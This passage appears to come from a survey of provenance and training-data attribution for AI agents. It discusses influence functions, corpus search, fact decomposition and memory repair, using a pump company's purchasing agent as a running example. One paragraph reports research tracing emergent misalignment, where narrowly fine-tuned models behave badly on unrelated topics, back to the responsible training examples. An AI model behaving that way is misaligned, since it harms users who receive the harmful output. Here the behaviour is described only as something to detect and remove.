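Another family of methods avoids this assumption by replaying the recorded training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that earlier versions of these methods assumed a simpler training algorithm than developers now use. They compared the methods' estimates with the true effect of skipping one example at one step. Modelling the real algorithm raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate, and from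 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. Both tests covered further training of an existing model, which is much shorter than training from scratch.

### Searching the corpus for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks for word-for-word matches between a response and this corpus:

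1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears in the corpus and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping stretches for display and ranks the documents by how many words, especially rare ones, they share with the prompt and response.

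This takes 4.46 seconds on average, because the developers built an index in advance that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a piece of the response, the program looks up where that piece would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side.

Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output or as evidence for it. In the two-document example, the tool would find "plant is closed until" in the holiday notice and probably miss the article, which has "shut" where the model has "closed". The notice happens to be the influential document here, but the tool would have retrieved it even if it had had no effect on the output.

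Paraphrase also makes code harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a method that compares overlapping fingerprints, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first. The merging in step 4 can also mislead readers because, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes, a merged highlight may never occur whole in the corpus.

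For agents, the larger limitation is that actions contain little text to match against the training corpus. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A purchase order would probably contain few matching tokens too.

### Grammar is easier to trace than facts

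Plain word search has outperformed gradient methods at finding the documents that state a fact. The usual baseline is BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues taught a model new facts and tried to find the training examples that stated them. BM25 did better than both the gradient method and the search by meaning that they tested. In 2025, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar to trace facts to pretraining data, and BM25 again found more of the documents that state a fact than TrackStar did. Sindlinger and colleagues review this history and add a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

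An influential document doesn't have to state the fact, so these results don't prove that the influence scores were wrong. Checking the scores requires knowing which documents the model learned from.

Sindlinger and colleagues train pairs of models. For a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they train one model with the sentences that contain it and one with those sentences filtered out of the corpus. They keep the test items that only the first model gets right. Each item has a correct and an incorrect version, for example "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They rank the training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two versions, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

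| What the item tests | Top ten with the property, best result |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and comparing gradients without a Hessian did worst overall. BM25 found the right sentences for "himself" every time, but in this test it did worse on facts than the best influence method.

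Facts were hard to remove. To delete "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the researchers cut every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and every sentence that mentioned only one of them if that name was uncommon. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus dropped only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it had evidently learned to give many of the right answers from something else. Only 261 facts met the test's condition.

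Among the ten training sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such a fragment can still affect the model's answers, because each mention of a city makes that city a more likely answer to any question about capitals. Deleting the sentences about Warsaw helped the model get Prague right by removing a competing answer. The models are small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text, and the researchers trained each from a single random start.

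### Fictitious facts, repetition and distractors

The CATT benchmark, from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented things. In one task, the documents teach that a made-up function always returns a certain value. In the other, they teach arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues, such as that stalled vehicles go to the queue called Birch. The model can't have known these facts before fine-tuning, so it must have learned each one from the documents that state it.

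The researchers then vary how many documents state each fact, wording each document differently. They can also add distractors, which copy the format of the test question but concern a different function. If N documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, scored about 0.9 with one document per function but below 0.1 with fifty, while EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors lowered EK-FAC's score and brought TRAK's close to zero regardless of the number of documents. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 even without distractors, and no gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout, partly because an invented name appears almost nowhere else, whereas a report of a real fire at a real supplier would share its vocabulary with thousands of others.

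Some loss from repetition is reasonable because, as with the article and the email, a perfect leave-one-out score would be near zero for each of fifty documents that teach the same fact. But the researchers found that the standard calculation also discarded useful information, and that two changes recovered it.

The first change is to replace the usual loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives to a token. The gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the new one, and this factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with probability 0.5 but only 0.02 at probability 0.98. The usual loss therefore gives very little weight to the words that the model has learned best, including the word that states the fact. The second change is to average the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in a document, because averaging all of them can hide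 one relevant word among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

With distractors and fifty documents per function, the simplest gradient comparison scored 0.01. Averaging the top ten tokens alone raised the score to 0.30, the alternative loss alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00.

Yu and colleagues checked the new loss on the older benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained, and measured how much accuracy on the facts fell. At the largest deletion, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. So the new scores identify documents that affect the model's accuracy, as well as ones that look right to a reader. CATT tests only single-token answers from models fine-tuned on a single task, which is far from the task of finding one newspaper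 article in a pretraining corpus.

The way a study measures success can also determine which method comes out best. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a sentence a model has written and train one version of the model to make it slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely. They then rank training examples by how much their losses differ between the two versions. To score a method, they take one training step on its top-ranked examples and measure how far the probability of the sentence moves. On Wikipedia abstracts, the top ten examples from their method moved it by 78% and BM25's by 57%, while TrackStar's moved it by 9%, the same as ten random examples. Yet TrackStar was the best method for facts in the paired-model test. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of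 Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### What it costs to check by retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran the most thorough check. They used influence functions to find sentences that help a model learn 15 grammatical patterns without containing them. For each pattern and each of five starting models, they deleted the 60,000 most influential of these sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. For every pattern and every model, this lowered accuracy more than deleting similar sentences at random. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

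The check took 270 trained models, each with 67 million parameters, and about 5,700 GPU-hours. OLMo-2-32B has almost 500 times as many parameters and was trained on a vastly larger corpus, so nobody is likely to repeat the check for the models that companies use as agents. The experiment shows that the top 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but not that any one sentence's score predicts the effect of deleting it.

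For 14 of the 15 patterns, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. The Wikipedia results suggest that facts behave similarly. If so, there may be no single document behind "Supplier A's plant is closed until March".

### Who can trace what

The pump company probably couldn't use any of these methods itself. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the trained model, its architecture and settings, the training data, and enough computing power as the normal requirements for attribution. An outsider can instead train a stand-in model and compute scores on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that this works reasonably well only if the stand-in has the same type of architecture as the original, even when the outsider can query the original. But they assume that the outsider has the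 training data, which vendors of closed models don't release. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of the data, but the summary wouldn't show whether a particular article was included.

| | Tracing within an agent | Tracing to the training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Object traced | A statement in the brief or memory, or an action | A statement or tendency that comes from the weights |
| Can software log the link? | It can log what the model read and wrote, but not what influenced it | It can log which documents the model trained on at each step, but not which one taught it a fact |
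| Ground truth | Original sources, and repeated runs with a fact removed | Retraining without some documents, or invented facts with known sources |
| Who has access | Whoever has the logs and can run the agent | Usually only the model's developer, except for fully open models |
| What a correction involves | Editing a line and whatever came from it | Retraining or fine-tuning, or putting the right fact in the brief |
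| Question answered | Which text led to this action? | Which documents made the model likely to produce this? |

### Telling the brief from the weights

It makes sense to check that the fact came from training before searching trillions of tokens for its source. The simplest test is to ask the model about Supplier A without the brief. If it still answers that the plant is closed until March, the weights contain the claim.

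Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used this test on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked for names from Wikipedia passages in three ways, without showing the passages, and counted a name as known if any attempt produced it. The models produced roughly half of the names. Several phrasings are necessary because a model may produce a name in response to one phrasing but not another.

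A positive result shows that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did so in the run under investigation. Context can also keep a model from using facts it can recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models that answered correctly without a passage disregarded that answer in over 60% of cases when a passage, even an irrelevant one, preceded the question. So an agent may answer correctly when asked about the fire and still not use that fact while making a purchase.

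Planting a different value gives more direct evidence. For example, the investigator changes "March" to "June" in the memory line and runs the agent again. If the agent now tells the manager "June", it is reading the brief, and if it still says "March", it is probably relying on its weights. Replacing Supplier A with an invented company gives even stronger evidence, because the weights can't contain anything about it. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) combines the two tests for agents by first eliciting the model's belief and then planting evidence against it.

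A planted conflict shows which source a model follows when the two disagree, but in the original run they may have agreed. The result can also depend on how the source is presented. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a claim the same and changed only how authoritative its source appeared, and this changed how often models followed it. The type of fact matters too. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are slower to accept new values for facts that change often than for facts that never do. A plant's closure date is the kind that changes often, so an agent might keep using an old date even when the correct one is in its context.

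Agents also handle such conflicts inconsistently. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks with tools, and none dealt reliably with false claims, mismatched identities and outdated information. Some of the conflicts the models missed affected their tool calls. One planted value in one run is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator should try several.

When the brief and the training data agree, the output can't show which one the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the model's internal state with and without a document in the brief, and used the change to predict whether the document had been in the training data. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the method would rank them correctly 71–95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 55–60% for methods that look only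 at how probable the document's text is. The internal signal shows that training has left a trace, but the researchers say it can't certify which source the model used for a particular answer. The method also failed on a benchmark where the two sets of documents were harder to tell apart by topic.

Brink and colleagues come closer to identifying the source of a single answer. They use a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activity as it answers. They trained it on cases with only one possible source. Either the model had learned a name that the passage omitted, or the passage contained a name the model hadn't learned. The best version scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and a simple version was right 92–99% of the time on two other sets of questions.

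Then they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage as a decoy. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The complex probe had apparently learned to detect repeated words. Each model also needs its own probe, and the method works poorly when an answer contains no clear name, as would a decision not to order from someone.

An investigator could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models respond. When they removed or replaced the document in a model's working memory after it had answered a question, the model's account of its source never changed. They then took two runs with the same answer, one based on a document and one not, and copied the stored state of the question and answer from one to the other. The model's account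 matched the run the state came from every time, although the document and the words of the answer stayed the same.

This gives more reason to trust self-reports than the failures with citations might suggest, because the model's account depends on some state left over from producing the answer. But that state may record only that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model had initially given the expected account, so the experiment doesn't show how often such accounts are right.

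### When the brief supplies the fact and training supplies the response

In the original purchase, the closure line made the agent choose Supplier B, but the line contains no instruction to avoid a supplier whose plant is closed. Another model might have asked Supplier A whether it had seals in a warehouse. The agent got the fact from the brief, but its tendency to respond by choosing another supplier came from training.

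Suppose a vendor fine-tunes the agent's model on conversations in which cautious buyers drop any supplier with a reported disruption. An investigator runs the old and new models with and without the closure line and counts how often each one orders from Supplier B (the figures are invented).

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 30% |
| After fine-tuning | 5% | 95% |

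Removing the line lowers the rate by 90 points for the new model but only 25 for the old one, so testing only the new model would make the line look like the whole explanation. Fine-tuning adds 65 points when the line is present and has no effect when it is absent. It makes no sense to divide responsibility for the order between the line and the fine-tuning, because most of the effect needs both.

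Tracing a tendency like this to training data requires a different query. An ordinary influence function starts from one piece of text and favours documents with similar wording, so it can miss the vendor's conversations, which may never mention Supplier A, a fire or seals. Kowal and colleagues instead start from a concept. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and replace ∇L(q) in the formula with the gradient of the activity along that direction.

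They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. Each training set was half harmless examples and half bad ones. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the model scored lower for "evil" behaviour. Training on only those examples made it score higher. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the direction, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions and took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,161.

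The pump company has neither the vendor's conversations nor the model's weights, but it can still change how the agent responds. It could add a purchasing rule requiring the agent to ask about existing stock before rejecting a supplier, then run the same order again with the closure line still in the brief.

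## How small the tracked unit should be

The pump company can't see its model's training data, but it can decide what its own software records. It has to choose how much text each link covers. A link from a memory line can lead to a whole document or to the one sentence the line is based on.

The events of January offer a simple argument for linking whole documents. The model read one short article and one short email. An accountant with links to both can read them in two minutes and see the reporter's sentence about one production hall alongside the rest of the article. The program already has both documents' identifiers, so it can link to them without relying on a model to pick out the relevant sentence and risking that it picks the wrong one.

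Suppose the source is a consultant's 30-page report on suppliers. Its prices come from signed contracts, but Supplier A's reopening date comes from a phone call with someone who was guessing. The agent's memory holds 40 lines from the report, each linked only to the report as a whole. If the date turns out to be wrong, the company has to either distrust all 40 lines or check them one by one. If each line were linked to the passage it came from, the company could withdraw the date and keep the prices.

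### What each unit can answer

Wang and colleagues list six levels at which a developer can trace an agent. They suggest whole runs for a rough audit, steps for debugging, tool calls and their parameters for blocking unsafe actions, and single claims for checking facts. Spans of words are the finest level and take the most resources to trace.

| Unit | A question it can answer | In the purchase |
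|---|---|---|
| Run | Which agent placed the order, and when? | The purchasing agent, on 3 February |
| Step | Where did the mistake come in? | Where the model condensed two texts in January |
| Tool call | Which request returned this text? | A search of the memory returned the closure line |
| Parameter | Where did this value come from? | The quantity, 500, came from the manager's request |
| Fact | What supports this statement? | The article supports the closure of one hall |
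| Word span | Which words make the difference? | "One of the plant's two production halls" |

A finer link can't always replace a coarser one. A perfect record of which words support the closure line doesn't show which run used that line. Tracing parameters matters most when a wrong value does immediate damage. If the agent also paid invoices, the company would want to know where an account number came from before sending money, but could check the wording of the agent's reports later. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend tracking parameters during the run when tools can do serious harm, and checking claims afterwards when an agent only answers low-risk questions from documents.

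### Splitting a text into facts

Linking facts requires somebody to decide where one fact ends and the next begins. Most current methods descend from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who defined an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A model proposed a list of facts for each biography, people corrected the list, and other people checked each relevant fact against Wikipedia. The score is a simple fraction:

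FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

In 2023, ChatGPT put an average of 4.4 facts in each sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If a mixed sentence gets a single label, supported or unsupported, that label will be wrong for at least one of its facts.

Trying to split a sentence into individual facts by hand shows the difficulty. Suppose Supplier A's email of 10 January contained the sentence, "After last week's fire, our plant is closed until March unless inspectors clear it sooner."

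| Piece | What is missing | Rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| There was a fire last week. | The place and the week | A fire broke out at Supplier A's plant in early January. |
| Our plant is closed. | The owner and the date | Supplier A's plant was closed on 10 January. |
| The plant will stay closed until March. | The condition | On 10 January, Supplier A expected its plant to stay closed until March unless inspectors cleared it sooner. |
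| Inspectors may clear the plant. | What would follow | (Now part of the fact above) |

The four pieces have become three facts, and the longest contains a date, an expectation and a condition, so it's no longer clear that it is a single fact. But the shorter version could mislead the purchasing agent if the inspectors finished in January. Even the line the company saved, "Supplier A's plant is closed until March", has no year, so an agent that retrieved it the following January could mistake it for current information.

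### Different splitters, different facts

Splitting has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) take a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states and cut it down step by step until they reach "California exists". Splitting the closure line the same way would yield "Supplier A has a plant".

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compares six methods of splitting the same machine-written biographies into facts. Depending on the method, each biography yielded an average of 20.0 to 42.3 facts supported by the original text, and the biographies' FActScore changed too. The most productive method used examples that the researchers had split by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements reduce to properties of things and relations between them. Even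 this method didn't separate the fact that Alfred Hitchcock had died from the date or place of his death. A method that relied on grammar turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four more recent methods, all using the same OpenAI model, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. In the set they checked for accuracy, the methods produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims. Much of this gap comes from how the methods decide which sentences contain a checkable fact. VeriScore, which produced the fewest claims, found claims in only 68% of the sentences that people had marked as containing one. DnD, which produced the most, also extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that people had marked as containing none. For tracing, VeriScore's omissions are probably worse than DnD's extra claims, because a fact that isn't extracted can't be linked to its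 source. Two companies with identical logs could also report very different shares of facts with a known source if they used different methods.

### Facts that lose their context

Individual facts extracted from an answer usually seem faithful to it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that, in a hand check of 410 extracted claims, 409 were faithful to the original answer and 397 made sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, reports a similar check that found problems in 11 of 120 split segments. Most were minor, though five slightly changed the meaning.

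A fact can make sense by itself and still mislead someone looking for its source. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, who says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. The statement "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and call the statement false.

They therefore test whether adding context changes the verdict on a claim. A model rewrites each claim to include all the context it can find, a program searches for evidence for the short and long versions separately, and the model judges both. Their results add up to different verdicts for 11.5–13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. For another 7–10%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the long one. In their illustration, the evidence found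 for "Miller has been described as an architect" is about a man who designs buildings, while the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. A fact-checker might not notice, since the verdict is the same. For someone tracing a fact, this is the worse failure, because the link leads to a real document about the wrong Miller. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by the model, which did all the rewriting and judging.

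Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, measured how much restoring a fact's context helps a checker. They took 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, and counted a check as correct only if it reached the right verdict from a document about the right person. The checker was correct on 68.7% of bare facts, and three ways of adding context raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%. On unsupported claims, accuracy rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%, so for most of these the checker still either accepted the claim or matched it to the wrong person.

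Adding context can make a claim harder to support. If a claim about a medal also gives the winner's birthday and club, a document that confirms only the medal no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett found this kind of harmful addition in 1.7% of rewritten claims with a cautious prompt and 9.6% with a looser one. Their "molecular fact" contains enough context to identify what the claim is about, and among the versions that do so, it is the one that the most documents would fully support. To write one, a model first checks whether the name is ambiguous and identifies what sort of detail would settle it, such as a profession, and then adds that detail.

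This helps with names but not with a condition like the one about the inspectors. Conditions matter even more in conversation. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) points out that many statements in customer calls are intentions, and that the meaning that matters to the business can lie in a phrase such as "after I move".

### Keeping the condition with the fact

Two recent methods handle conditions in opposite ways. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits a statement further but keeps the pieces attached. It stores a core fact, such as France's population being 64.5 million, and adds separate qualifiers for the year and for the exclusion of overseas departments. A checker can then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the population figure. In the pump company example, the core fact would be that the plant is closed until March, with qualifiers for the date of the email and the possibility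 that inspectors clear the plant early.

On ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores were consistently but only slightly closer to human scores than those of two other methods. The average difference from human scores was 0.079 to 0.085 for TriQua, depending on the model that did the checking. It was 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore, which keeps qualifying details inside the claim, and 0.085 to 0.101 for a method that uses separate triples.

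*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead regroups atomic facts into larger units. A laboratory result is hard to judge without its normal range, and a treatment can be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic facts from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", 970 of which contained only one fact. They merged a recommendation with the findings behind it, and a condition with what depends on it. They kept a false statement separate when its neighbours were true, so that grouping wouldn't hide the error.

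Across three datasets, checking snippets found false statements at least as well as checking single facts, with 24–73% fewer calls to the checking model. Among the kinds of statement that the annotators merged, the largest gain was for chains of causes and conditions. This suggests that, instead of making units as small as possible, it is better to separate two statements if one could be false while the other stays true and useful, and to keep them together if the second can't be judged without the first. By that rule, the inspectors stay with the March date, and Supplier A's prices get their own lines.

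### Whether splitting improves the checking

Splitting a claim into parts should make errors easier to find. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a checker reading a whole sentence can find strong evidence for two of its three parts and miss that the evidence contradicts the third. But results are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

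Part of the explanation may be that wrongful rejections accumulate when a sentence is split, because a common rule rejects the sentence if any part fails. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, whatever their length, and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into four parts then has a 1 − 0.95⁴ chance of rejection, or about 19%. To keep that chance at 5%, the checker would have to be considerably more accurate on the short parts than on whole sentences.

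*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim helps when each part comes with evidence chosen for that part, but can be useless or harmful when the evidence is coarse and the verdicts on the parts are unreliable. So cutting a text into facts doesn't by itself make tracing finer. If a sentence cites three documents and each of its four facts inherits all three, an investigator still has to read three documents to check any one fact. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators avoided this by giving each fact only the relevant timestamps in a recording.

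Agent memories often store short facts but link them to long stretches of conversation. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) links each fact to the whole sessions it came from, and when the system merges similar facts, the merged fact keeps the links to all their sessions. *Memory-R2* (2026) tags each fact with a single turn of the conversation, which is much quicker to check. *AtomMem* (2026) also has the model replace pronouns and phrases like "last Friday" before it stores anything, since nobody can interpret them later without the conversation.

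Some systems also use units larger than the smallest possible fact. *PACE* (2026) prompts the model to keep together details that belong to the same real-world assertion. *LMMR* (2026) describes a memory that holds both paragraphs and shorter fragments, each in its original words and linked to its source. With such a memory, the purchasing agent could use a short fragment while the accountant read the paragraph around it.

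### Databases that give each statement a source

Some databases have linked sources to single statements for years. A nanopublication, a format that began in the life sciences, records one small scientific claim and has three parts. The assertion is the claim, for example that a certain gene is involved in a certain disease. The provenance records where the claim came from, such as an experiment or a paper. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when. For the closure line, the assertion would be the closure, the provenance would list the article and the email, and the publication information would name the model that wrote the line on 10 January. Separating the last two parts prevents the common mistake of treating whoever entered a fact as its source.

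Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, works on a far larger scale. Each statement can have references and, as in TriQua, qualifiers. An editor attaches a reference to the whole statement, including its qualifiers. If the closure line had two references, a reader couldn't tell which one gave the date, just as with Zep's plain list of parents. Even a single statement can therefore be too large a unit for tracing a detail such as the date.

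Even when every statement has a reference, the references can be poor. Many Wikidata references record only that a program imported the value from some language edition of Wikipedia. Such a reference is accurate and may help an editor trace a copying error, but it gives a reader little reason to believe the value. An agent that links every memory to "conversation of 10 January" would have the same weakness.

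### Whether finer links help readers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested finer links on people. Its program splits an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then matches them. Readers see a card for each relevant claim in the papers, coloured by whether the answer includes it or leaves it out. The comparison interface highlighted sentences in the answer, and clicking one brought up the original text from the paper.

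The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars, one with each interface, while asking an AI questions about four papers.

| Average result | Sentence highlights | Claim cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
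| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Of the four differences, only those in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less when they saw its answers broken into claims, but they didn't edit its drafts more. Several blamed the time limit of about 20 minutes per task and the slow system, which took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Others found the screen cluttered.

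Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't show that claim-level links fail. They measured how many words people changed, not whether people found the errors, and someone who corrects the one false number in a draft has barely edited it. Lower trust helps only if people doubt the right claims, which the study didn't test. The comparison interface already linked sentences to the exact source text, so the results don't show how either interface compares with a link to a whole paper. An accountant looking for the cause of one order also has a stronger reason to open the sources than a volunteer editing a draft about Mars.

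One study that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. This is a reason to show sources, but not to prefer any particular size of link. One of the NASA participants asked for more help finding where in a paper a claim appears, because in their experience errors often come from stripping away context. Linking a fact to a highlighted passage inside the full document would provide that help.

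### A comparison of units

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give investigators the same failures with links of different sizes. They could plant one known mistake in each of several dozen agent runs and record the correct word-level links. They could then merge these into coarser links, so that no version contains a wrong link that the others lack. They would randomly assign investigators links to documents, tool calls, separate facts, or facts with the passage highlighted in its document, all in the same interface.

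The experiment would mainly measure how often people find the planted mistake, how long they take, and how many correct facts they discard with it. The runs should include short documents on one subject and long ones that mix reliable and unreliable facts, since the case for each unit size depends on which kind the agent reads. Some of the mistakes should be facts that lost a date or condition when a model extracted them from a document. A second round should replace the correct links with links from two real splitters, to measure how much of the benefit remains despite the splitters' errors.

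Links to whole documents will probably work as well as finer links when the documents are short, like the article and the email. With the consultant's 30-page report, investigators who have only document links will probably take longer and discard more good prices than those with finer links. If they don't, the company doesn't need to split documents into smaller units.

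## How much of a fact's history must be kept

The company also has to decide how many links to store, however finely it splits its documents. In January, the agent wrote "Supplier A's plant is closed until March". By mid-February, it had used that line to write three more: that Supplier A can't deliver seals, that Supplier B is the default supplier, and that the spring budget for seals must rise. Supplier A then wrote that the plant had never closed. Correcting the first line doesn't change the other three, and the agent will keep reading them.

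Some researchers want the program to record every parent of every line, so that anyone who corrects a mistake can find everything that depends on it. Others think a well-chosen subset of the links is enough, because many conclusions still hold without one of their parents.

### Withdrawing every descendant

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) take the first view. When somebody deletes or corrects an item in an agent's memory, their system follows the recorded links to every descendant and withdraws them, so that the agent can't read them during the repair. It then tries to write replacements from material that is still valid. The agent can use a replacement only if it passes a set of tests and any withdrawn parents it needs have new versions that passed too. Not every repair is worth making, so the system picks the group of repairs with the greatest value after subtracting a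 weighted cost.

Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected items in service after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool. MEMOREPAIR left none, which follows from its design as long as the links are complete. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide everything beyond it, so an item at the end of a longer chain is more likely to be missed. The figures are close to those expected if each item depended on a chain of 19 links, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is about 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is about 62%.

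By this measure, a record with small gaps is nearly worthless, but the measure counts every descendant left in service as a failure, even if it is still true. Withdrawing descendants can take true ones out of service. On a benchmark of tool use, after corrections MEMOREPAIR returned 45% of the descendants it considered repairable, and after deletions only 22%. The tests don't show how many of the others had become false.

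### Descended, changed and wrong

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, make the case for a partial record. They distinguish three sets of conclusions that a correction can affect:

- conclusions that descended from the corrected fact, directly or through other conclusions
- conclusions whose correct answer changes when somebody corrects the fact
- conclusions whose stored answer is now wrong

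Suppose the purchasing rules require the agent to avoid a supplier if (A) its plant is closed or (B) a recall covers its seals. Both are true, and the agent stores "yes, avoid it". Somebody then corrects A to false. Although the agent used A to reach its conclusion, the recall still makes "yes" correct, so the stored answer needs no repair. The table adds three variations, including two in which the model made a mistake when it first applied the rule.

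| Before the correction of A | Stored answer | Correct answer, before and after | Descended from A? | Correct answer changes? | Stored answer now wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | Yes | Yes, yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only A true | Yes | Yes, no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and B both true, model made a mistake | No | Yes, yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only A true, model made a mistake | No | Yes, no | Yes | Yes | No |

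In the last row, the correction happens to make a wrong answer right. A repair system only has to reach the conclusions with a "yes" in the last column. In the main tests with DeepSeek Flash, which applied every rule correctly, these made up about a quarter of the descendants (682 of 2,630).

### Half the descendants, nearly all the mistakes

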